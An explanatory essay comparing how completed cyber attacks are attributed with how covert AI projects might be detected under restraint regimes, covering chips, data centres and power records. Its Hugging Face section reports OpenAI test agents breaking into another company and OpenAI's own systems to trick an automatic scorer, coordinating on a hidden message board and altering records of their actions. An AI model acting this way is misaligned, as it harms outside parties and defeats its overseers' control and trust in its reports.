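# Attributing an ongoing AI project compared with attributing a completed cyber attack

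## What is being attributed in each case?

In computer security, attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack on a computer system. According to Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), the first large case between states came to light in 1998, when American investigators began tracing a series of intrusions into the Department of Defense, NASA and several universities. The investigators eventually attributed the intrusions, with reasonable certainty, to the Russian government.

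AI governance has a task that looks similar. Some researchers want states to stop one another from building AI that they consider too dangerous, whether by treaty, chip export controls or the threat of sabotage. Such arrangements for stopping dangerous AI development are called restraint regimes. Whoever runs one has to judge whether a forbidden project exists, and whose it is, while the work is still going on rather than after it has caused damage.

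Attack attribution means identifying who carried out and who ordered a cyber operation that has already taken place. Project attribution means establishing that an AI project exists, what it is building, who directs it and how far along it is, before it does harm.

The two tasks start from different facts. In August 2012, an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco disabled 30,000 workstations at once. It was clear that something had happened, and investigators had to find out who had done it. An inspector outside a large data centre may already know who owns it, but cannot see whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions, which the rules might allow, or to train a new and more capable model, which they might forbid. The problem is worse if nobody has found the data centre.

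### The levels of attack attribution

"Who did it?" has more than one correct answer even after an ordinary intrusion. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) shows why with an invented case. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, hijacks a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, and uses it to take remote control of a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. George belongs to a Russian criminal group whose head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's Federal Security Service. Two weeks before the intrusion, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

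Lin finds three levels of attribution in this story. The first is the machine, which is Karen's computer and any computers behind it in the chain. The second is the human operator, George, who pressed the keys. The third is the party ultimately responsible, which Lin calls the adversary, and the facts don't settle who that is. George may have acted alone, for the gang, or (through the gang) for Russia. One could even make a case against China because of his passport, or against Greece because he was sitting there. In Lin's view, without broad political agreement on how to assign responsibility, the choice among these is partly a matter of policy. He distinguishes "who did it?" from "who is to blame?".

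An answer at one level often gives clues to the next but does not settle it. Which level matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A victim who wants to stop the damage needs to find the machine causing it, while a government that wants to punish or deter needs to know whom to blame.

Rid and Buchanan's Q model divides the work of attribution by the kind of question investigators ask. The tactical level concerns how the intrusion worked, the operational level concerns the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level concerns who is responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from the tactical level to the strategic level. Analysts can read the method of entry from traces in the victim's network, but to explain the motive they must form and test hypotheses. For Rid and Buchanan, the goal is to identify an organisation or a government. Individual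 hackers matter mainly as links to one, since intruders wear no uniforms and their tools carry no national markings.

Both schemes begin with an incident. Investigators start from comparatively firm evidence and work towards a contested political judgement. An investigator looking for an AI project may have no such starting point.

### Four questions about a project

Attributing an ongoing AI project means establishing whether the project exists, what it is building, who directs it, and how close it is to finishing. Once a cyber attack is complete, its existence and progress are no longer in question, and it has usually left enough evidence to show what it did. Only the question of who directed it remains fully open, and the cyber literature is largely about that question.

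**Does it exist?** Damage usually shows that an attack took place. Lin notes, however, that nobody investigates a malfunction that has left no clue, and that clues sometimes surface long afterwards. Rid and Buchanan add that other intelligence, the geopolitical context or even intuition can alert analysts to malicious activity before it begins. They treat this as an occasional departure from the usual order, but it is the closest attack attribution comes to project attribution.

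This may be the usual order under a restraint regime. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a secret programme, possibly in secret data centres. The second is an established company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that the authorities know about and that generally obeys the law. The third is academics and small groups with few resources, perhaps acting out of conviction. For the company, verification means monitoring an organisation whose identity and location are known. For the state programme, the main difficulty may be discovering that it exists. Such a programme is a covert project, meaning AI development that is forbidden or undeclared under a restraint regime and deliberately hidden. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips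 are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise treats detecting hidden computing capacity as a separate problem from controlling known chips and from preventing anyone from acquiring more without oversight. It criticizes earlier proposals for not working out where verification stops being feasible as violations require less computing.

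**What is it building?** Characterisation means judging what a known activity is for, as distinct from finding it or naming its owner. Attack attribution involves some of this too. In another of Lin's examples, an employee finds that a spreadsheet has vanished, and network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted it. The IT staff still have to decide whether she did it on purpose, did it by mistake, or had an intruder working through her machine. Rid and Buchanan observe that a small power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. But in these cases the act is over, and investigators already have its result when they try to interpret it.

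With an AI project, it is uncertain whether prohibited work is happening at all. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a company like OpenAI could keep serving its existing models but would have to stop frontier research. The same staff, building and chips could be used for either. Everything that a cyber attack investigator struggles to find out about a suspect might already be public about the company, yet an inspector would be no closer to knowing whether it was still doing that research.

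Lin's levels carry over fairly well to the question of who directs an AI project. The data centre corresponds to the machine, the researchers correspond to George, and a board of directors or a government may be the party ultimately responsible. The order of discovery can differ, though. An attack investigator usually starts with a machine and may never identify the government responsible, whereas someone looking for a covert project may start by suspecting a government and never find the data centre.

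Even when a project's owner is known, the government's responsibility for it may be unclear. If inspectors catch a private company doing forbidden training, the company may have acted alone or on a ministry's orders, or officials may have known and done nothing. Lin draws a comparison with a warship that fires a missile in peacetime. States answer for their armed forces, so a government that claims the captain acted without orders must show this. He found it unclear how to apply such conventions to cyber incidents. A treaty's wording could reduce the difficulty. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party both to prohibit restricted research and to prevent it. On its face, this would put a government at fault for failing to stop a company, whoever gave the orders.

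**How close is it?** This question hardly arises after an attack, because the operation has already got far enough to draw attention. The campaign may still have run for years. Analysts discovered the main version of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, in 2010 and then traced earlier versions back to 2005. For an ongoing AI project, closeness has to be forecast, and spying can improve the forecast only to a limited extent. Scher and colleagues write that the AI field has no reliable way to predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities. If so, the developers themselves may not know how close they are, and a spy who read all their documents would be just as uncertain. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls this issue "threshold observability" and doubts the common assumption that great powers will see a rival's critical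 threshold before superintelligence arrives.

The lack of a completed event also affects how hard anyone looks. Rid and Buchanan say that the damage done or threatened often determines how much money and effort an investigation gets, and that a breach with no visible damage may get neither. An unfinished project has not yet done any damage, so the case for funding the search, and later for acting on the findings, has to rest on a prediction of harm. Governments may disagree about that prediction as much as about the evidence.

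### What two restraint regimes need to know

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wrote the draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone artificial superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to build it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. The treaty would leave today's AI in use. The coalition would restrict certain research and cap the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they use (FLOP). It would also forbid large unmonitored clusters of chips, measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100 AI chip. To enforce this, the parties need to know, early and continuously, where the chips are, including those already sold, and what they are being used for. Scher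 and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because once one exists, running it could cause catastrophe, and the controls would then have to extend to everyday use. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

The other regime does not need a signed agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival race towards a monopoly on advanced AI without responding. The rival's system would threaten everyone's survival if the rival lost control of it, and its competitors' survival even if it didn't. So states would disable threatening projects, and the expectation of this would deter them from starting such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, each state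 has to find out for itself whether a rival's project exists, whether it is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial service, and where to strike it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the targets as projects that states perceive as imminent threats to their survival, so each state also has to judge when to strike. If it strikes long before the threat is imminent, it may destroy something harmless, and if it waits too long, the system may already be finished.

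The two regimes therefore put different weight on the four questions. The treaty sets its limit well below the point of danger, and exceeding that limit is a violation whether or not the project would ever have produced superintelligence. Inspectors need to establish how the chips were used, and mostly don't need to forecast what the project would have produced. MAIM has no agreed limit, so the decision depends in large part on that forecast.

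Critics have challenged this point. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that deterrence by sabotage needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor and that each side has communicated to the other. One possible example they give is training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies as a key assumption that states can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal allows for. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics, hope that additional stabilising measures will help. The criticism seems right as far as it goes, but part of it also applies to the treaty, because a clear red line helps with clusters that inspectors can visit but not with finding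 clusters they don't know about.

### Errors, proof and confidence

Any such regime will sometimes be wrong, and a few terms help describe its errors. Suppose a landlord owns 200 flats and forbids dogs. He knows from the leases who lives in each flat, but he wants to know who is keeping a dog.

For a restraint regime, a false positive, or false alarm, is a finding that a forbidden project exists when it does not, and a false negative is a failure to find one that does.

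Suppose that four of the 200 flats have dogs. The base rate, which is the share of all the places or actors under examination that are in violation, is then 2 per cent. The landlord does not know this figure, and nobody would know it for covert AI projects, but it greatly affects how seriously he should take a report of barking.

The standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before acting on a finding, and it can vary with the action. For example, one neighbour's complaint may be enough for a landlord to knock on a tenant's door, but far from enough to evict the tenant.

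Analytic confidence is an intelligence service's rating (low, moderate or high) of how well its evidence supports a judgement. If a landlord suspects that a tenant is keeping a dog, one neighbour who thinks she heard something through the wall would justify low confidence, while a photograph, a vet's bill and complaints from two neighbours who have never met would justify high confidence. The rating is separate from how likely the judgement is to be true. The landlord might think a dog quite probable because this tenant kept one at his last address, and still have only low confidence in that opinion.

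Investigators can also have high confidence in an attribution while acknowledging a rival explanation. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant stated with high confidence that a hacking group it called APT1 belonged to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. According to Lin, Mandiant also acknowledged that a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers might instead have run a years-long espionage campaign just outside the unit's gates, doing work much like the unit's own. Mandiant could have high confidence because it was able to compare what it knew of the unit with intrusions against a broad range of victims from 2006 to 2013.

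## How do investigators work backward from an attack?

Most investigators begin with far less evidence than Mandiant had, perhaps a single computer behaving strangely, and work towards identifying a person, an organisation and sometimes a government. The analysts Rid and Buchanan interviewed distrusted checklists because every case is different and a new detail can overturn an earlier conclusion. The work still has a usual sequence, and the attack provides evidence at each stage.

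### From the first alarm to an accusation

An investigation usually starts with an indicator of compromise, a technical sign that an intruder has been in a network. It might be an internet address linked to past malicious activity, a file that matches known malware, or a series of actions typical of one hacking group. Organisations scan for these signs automatically because examining every computer closely would cost too much. Once analysts confirm one, they know which machine to examine and which weeks of records to save. They also have a victim, who normally wants the intruder found and will give them access voluntarily.

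Investigators next preserve what the intruder left behind. Some intruders alter the timestamps in log files, but concealment takes time, and Rid and Buchanan point out that the attempt can reveal how skilled the attackers are and how much they fear reprisal. Attackers can also shut down their own equipment at any moment. In February 2014 the security company Kaspersky published a report on Careto, a spying operation whose code contained Spanish slang, and the operators dismantled it within an hour. By then Kaspersky had already studied the code and had a copy that the operators could not withdraw.

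Those copies, together with the victim's logs, can show which outside computers the intruder used. Attackers often reuse machines to save money and effort, so a reused server can link a new break-in to an old one. How far investigators can trace an attacker through a server depends on who owns it. A rented server leads to a hosting company with registration records, and one that the attackers own may reveal their location. A hijacked one leads at first only to another victim, as with Karen's computer in Arkansas.

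Attackers reuse software too. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet also wrote a program called Duqu, because the two shared key components that were not widely available. Code that many groups use is much weaker evidence. Working habits can also be a clue. American prosecutors alleged in 2014 that five Chinese officers had set their equipment to check for instructions only during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. But an attacker can fairly easily fake working hours or plant Spanish slang.

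Attackers' mistakes are usually more convincing evidence. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" through registration records to a man called Chen Ping. He then found Chen's photo album and used pictures in a folder named "office" to identify a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai.

The target and the type of damage may suggest a motive. Stolen card numbers point to criminals, and stolen military plans point to an intelligence service. Saboteurs try to harm the victim, while spies try to avoid doing harm so that they can keep collecting information. The difficulty of an attack can also shorten the list of suspects. Whoever built Stuxnet knew the technical settings of Iran's centrifuges in detail and would have needed centrifuges of the same model for testing, which made private groups and most governments unlikely suspects.

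However, a short list can mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few local Shia activists had attacked Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had put the activists up to it, even if the evidence did not fully support a link.

The evidence in the network may not show who gave the orders. States can add intercepted calls, informants and satellite pictures, so Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty. During the investigation that began in 1998, military analysts even checked past overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. An intelligence service could in principle collect all this without an attack, but after an attack it knows where to look and what to look for.

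Finally, someone must decide whether to accuse anyone, and whom. If the stakes are high enough, a separate team may repeat the whole analysis first. The accusation need not name a state. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, gives the example of a breach at the defence company RUAG. The Swiss government's public account focused on the technical findings and named an espionage group, Turla.

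Governments also choose how much evidence to publish. Secrecy protects their sources, but Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible and lets outside analysts improve on it. Other possible victims can use the details to protect themselves. Publicity may also disrupt the attackers for a while. After Mandiant published its report on APT1, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication.

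### Sony Pictures, 2014

The FBI had an unusually good start in investigating the attack on Sony Pictures Entertainment in late November 2014. The attackers had destroyed systems, stolen large amounts of private data and put thousands of computers out of action. Sony reported the attack within hours and worked closely with the investigators. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility and threatened Sony's employees and the cinemas that showed its films. North Korea was an obvious suspect, because Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader, Kim Jong Un.

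On 19 December, less than a month later, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It gave three grounds in a press release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*:

- The malware resembled other malware that the FBI attributed to North Korean developers, down to specific lines of code and methods of deleting data.
- Internet addresses associated with North Korea had been in contact with addresses written into the malware.
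- The attackers' tools resembled those from a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies, which the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

The FBI added that it had further evidence, which it was withholding to protect sensitive sources and methods.

All three grounds link the attack to earlier activity, so they depend on the FBI having attributed that activity correctly, which readers of the press release could not check. Attackers can also copy one another's code and hijack one another's machines.

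Some specialists rejected the conclusion. Sam Glines, who ran the security company Norse, told CNN on 27 December that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible for orchestrating or initiating the attack. Within days, Norse pointed to a small group that included former Sony employees. Norse said the group had carried out the attack in stages over several months, and that North Korea had merely praised it once it became public. An inside job was reasonable to investigate, and Rid and Buchanan advise investigators never to rule out insiders at the outset. The published evidence could not settle the dispute, because a former employee might in principle have borrowed North Korean code.

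The public case against North Korea grew stronger afterwards. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said the attackers had sometimes failed to disguise their connections, exposing internet addresses that only North Koreans used. In September 2018 the Justice Department announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. In a complaint of more than 170 pages, investigators connected the Sony attack to other operations, partly through shared email and social media accounts. A criminal complaint is only an accusation, but this one contained far more evidence than the FBI had published in 2014.

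That evidence took almost four years to become public. Investigators could keep adding to the case because the attack was over and the facts of November 2014 would not change. A government that wanted to respond within weeks had to rely on the thinner case or on evidence it would not publish.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act by themselves, had run the attack from start to finish. The company's staff used AI tools of their own to reconstruct the sequence in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events.

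Hugging Face, the victim, knew when and where the intrusion had happened and had a detailed record of it, but did not know which AI model was behind the attack. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

Neither was right. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI explained that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. By then the company had deactivated the prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

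OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents had carried out the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI still thought of itself as a possible victim and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible.

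OpenAI therefore held the decisive records, and some of them were weeks old. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. About a month earlier, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board and agents going onto the internet without permission.

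Axios also reports that OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems on 19 July, the day of the alert that led to the discovery. If the alert was about that break-in, OpenAI discovered the earlier attack partly by chance, because its agents had carried out another one.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine some of the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had put the number of attacking agents at one or two, according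 to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. In July, OpenAI had written that its models broke in to get the solutions to the test. The August investigation found that the agents could already produce the expected answer to any task. As Forlini reports, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI's first public explanation was wrong even though the agents had written out their reasoning, whereas investigators of human hackers usually have to infer a motive from the targets.

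The investigators made their own judgements but relied on OpenAI for their material, which included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the week in which OpenAI discovered its own role. According to Forlini, some agents had also worked to alter the records of what they had done, which is a further reason for caution.

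The investigation revealed an AI project that outsiders could not observe. Before July, nobody at Hugging Face could have inspected OpenAI's research prototype or asked what it could do. Afterwards the public knew that it existed, that it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had led an attack on another company. This may be the best evidence that attributing an attack can sometimes substitute for attributing a project.

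This is unlikely to happen often. OpenAI was a well-known developer that found the evidence on its own systems and disclosed it publicly a day later. People running a covert project would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

The attack also gave public authorities a reason to demand records. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, and California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over inadequate testing and safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 such incidents public. The allegations are unproven, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the figures are right, one attack led investigators to dozens of incidents that the public had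 not heard about.

### Volt Typhoon and intrusion without damage

Sony and Hugging Face both knew that an attacker had harmed them. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with suspected links to the Chinese state, is a middle case between a destructive attack and an unfinished project. It has been active since mid-2021, mostly against critical infrastructure. Microsoft first disclosed its activity in May 2023, alongside a joint advisory from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest intelligence partners. The group had not disrupted anything and seemed to be trying to keep its access for as long as possible without anyone noticing.

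Much of the usual method still worked. Analysts could study the break-ins, and the owners of the networks had good reason to help remove the intruders. Analysts had less outside software to compare, because the group relied on tools already in its victims' systems. But the group also hid its activity behind a network of hijacked home and small-office routers, which investigators could trace, and a takedown in the United States disrupted that network in January 2024. The targets were also a clue to who was behind the break-ins. In 2021 the group had entered communications infrastructure in the Pacific that the United States would need for military logistics in a conflict with China.

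Detection was harder because there was no damage. Nearly two years passed between the first known activity and the public disclosure, whereas Sony had called the FBI within hours. SWP notes more generally that the visible effects of sabotage make it easier to identify what the attackers did and probably intended. In espionage cases, investigators need longer to connect many separate pieces of evidence.

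The purpose of the intrusions was even harder to determine. A spy and a saboteur waiting for a war will behave alike for years, since both want to get in and stay in without causing disruption. The type of damage would normally help investigators tell them apart, but these intrusions had caused none. SWP observes that technical evidence alone is a poor guide to strategic intent, especially when intruders want access only for possible later use. American intelligence agencies concluded that the intrusions looked more like preparation for offensive action than intelligence gathering. Microsoft reached a similar view with moderate confidence.

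Chinese organisations published two reports that instead linked Volt Typhoon to a criminal ransomware group. SWP doubts this, because such groups tend to claim their break-ins openly to pressure victims, and the reports gave no supporting evidence. Publicity did not stop Volt Typhoon. In August 2024 Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, judged that its operations were continuing unabated.

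The owners of the networks could remove Volt Typhoon without first deciding whether it was only spying or planned to cut off the power, because it had entered their systems unlawfully either way. A government that wanted to punish China for preparing sabotage had to get the purpose right as well.

Analysts have occasionally found a threat even earlier. In 2022 the security company Dragos and the US government discovered a toolkit, which Dragos called PIPEDREAM, before anyone had deployed it. Analysts could establish from the tools alone that they could cause physical disruption in power grids, water systems and factories. So investigators can sometimes investigate a threat before it causes damage, provided that they have the tools or the traces of a break-in to examine. An organisation that trains a forbidden model on its own chips need not break into anything, and there may be no victim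 with a reason to call the police or hand over logs.

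## What evidence does an unfinished AI project leave?

An AI project needs chips, and the chips need a building, electricity and cooling. The project also needs money and, for now, skilled people who talk to each other. All of these can leave traces long before the project harms anyone. However, investigators usually have to go looking for these traces, and ordinary data centres and research groups leave much the same ones.

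### Buildings and cooling equipment

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can make out a large data centre's main halls, substations, gas turbines and rows of backup generators in satellite pictures at 50-centimetre resolution. The cooling equipment is especially useful because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so counting the cooling towers and chillers gives a rough idea of how much power a site can use. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

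A series of satellite pictures can also show how far construction has got, sometimes more reliably than the owner's announcements. In October 2024 Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But a picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

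*Huawei Horinger*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, follows a campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Epoch's analysts judged that Building 1 was running by June 2025 because it was structurally complete and smears of colour on some cooling-tower fans suggested that the blades were moving. In March 2026 they saw what looked like vapour above Building 1's towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May the fans on Building 4 were moving too, and there were cars outside. The analysts estimate that by August the campus held about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

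Huawei built this campus openly, with an official ceremony at the start of work, and the capacity estimate also relies on company disclosures and a reported figure for how full the racks are. The analysts could not have learned from pictures alone which chips were inside or what the chips were computing. The Federation of American Scientists observes that once a building is finished, the only outward sign of activity may be vehicles, which show little more than that staff are probably there. It also considers this kind of imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

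*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, examines how large a site must be before outsiders are likely to notice it. It draws on a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. Ten megawatts is roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection weakens sharply below this size. This is a serious limitation when the target is a covert project.

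There is little evidence for that exact limit. The largest site that the program missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the test does not show how well the program detects sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study. They consider the study enough to show that detection is possible at that size. It does not establish the smallest site that a more determined search could find, and intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in public research.

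Another reason to expect detection to get harder is that smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* gives the comparison in a table.

| Computing capacity | Continuous power draw | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly on far larger buildings |
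| 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | about 100 kilowatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so seeing one on such a building would give an analyst a reason to examine it more closely. The smallest facility in the table fits entirely inside a 12-metre container.

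All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Horinger, at 81,000, falls within that range. They also say their work on concealment leaves a great deal of uncertainty.

Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but the pictures still show only the outside. Aircraft also need access to the airspace, which a government hiding a project would refuse. They have worked well where access was easy. In spring 2025, photographs from a flight over xAI's Colossus showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

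### Electricity

Chips in a data centre draw power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use more at some hours. Steady demand in a utility's records can therefore point to a possible site.

At 10 megawatts, however, the same pattern might come from a smelter, a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out some in China. At 100 kilowatts, the pattern might come from any of millions of mid-size American businesses.

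Utilities' electricity records are also hard to get, because a government running a secret project is unlikely to let utilities share them. A site with its own power supply may not appear in them.

Power records are more useful when combined with overhead images. A building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusual amount of electricity, and one that looks suspicious may use a normal amount, so checking both leaves fewer candidates. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but they have to be close by, so investigators must already suspect the site.

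Even good power records would show only that something large is running, and perhaps roughly how large it is. Meters inside a known data centre can reveal more about the computing work, but they require access to the building.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that buildings or power use will reliably expose a state determined to hide its project. The state could divide the work among many sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to be a useful signal. Chips also become more energy-efficient each year, so the same amount of computing becomes harder to notice. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both data centres and chips, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

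### Chip sales and ownership

AI chips are easier to track when they are first made because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A regime that monitored these companies could in principle record every new chip before anyone could hide it.

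Chips already sold would be harder to account for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset estimates who owns the world's AI chips, using company disclosures and the work of outside analysts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the dataset traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers, whom the dataset treats as one group. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

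Further work could probably identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is about 12 times Horinger's present capacity, which is too high to offer much reassurance. It also assumes that a covert project would use chips without a known owner, but a government might use chips that belong to an ordinary company.

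The count itself is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent, because it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the category for other owners. The percentage implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million "chips" are probably units of computing capacity rather than physical chips. The error was about as large as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

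Investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or who is using it. Another project at the institute had located data centres holding only about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the largest developers use. It estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 1.6 million. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Even for a famous laboratory inside a public company, the uncertainty is more than 18 times the capacity of Horinger.

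Smuggling shows how well investigators do when owners hide their chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, or that have otherwise gone missing, by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes unnoticed, its central estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of diverted chips is discovered, and the analysts allow for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

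Some of this evidence comes from discrepancies between records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not identify the buyers.

A buyer who has clearly obtained chips illegally may still be using them for an ordinary purpose. One broker described arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese company that makes electrical appliances. If a restraint regime found those chips, it would have uncovered hidden computing capacity, and possibly a breach of export controls, but not a forbidden AI project.

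When investigators catch a smuggler who has kept working for years, they can also uncover his earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to expect a higher detection rate for smuggling than for some other illegal trades. The same could be true of a covert project that bought its chips over several years through one supplier.

### Research on very few chips

Everything so far concerns the large amounts of computing a developer needs to train a leading model. Developers also need new methods, and finding those can take much less computing.

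Scher reports a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register clusters only from 16 H100-equivalents. Scher describes the smaller clusters as effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find every one.

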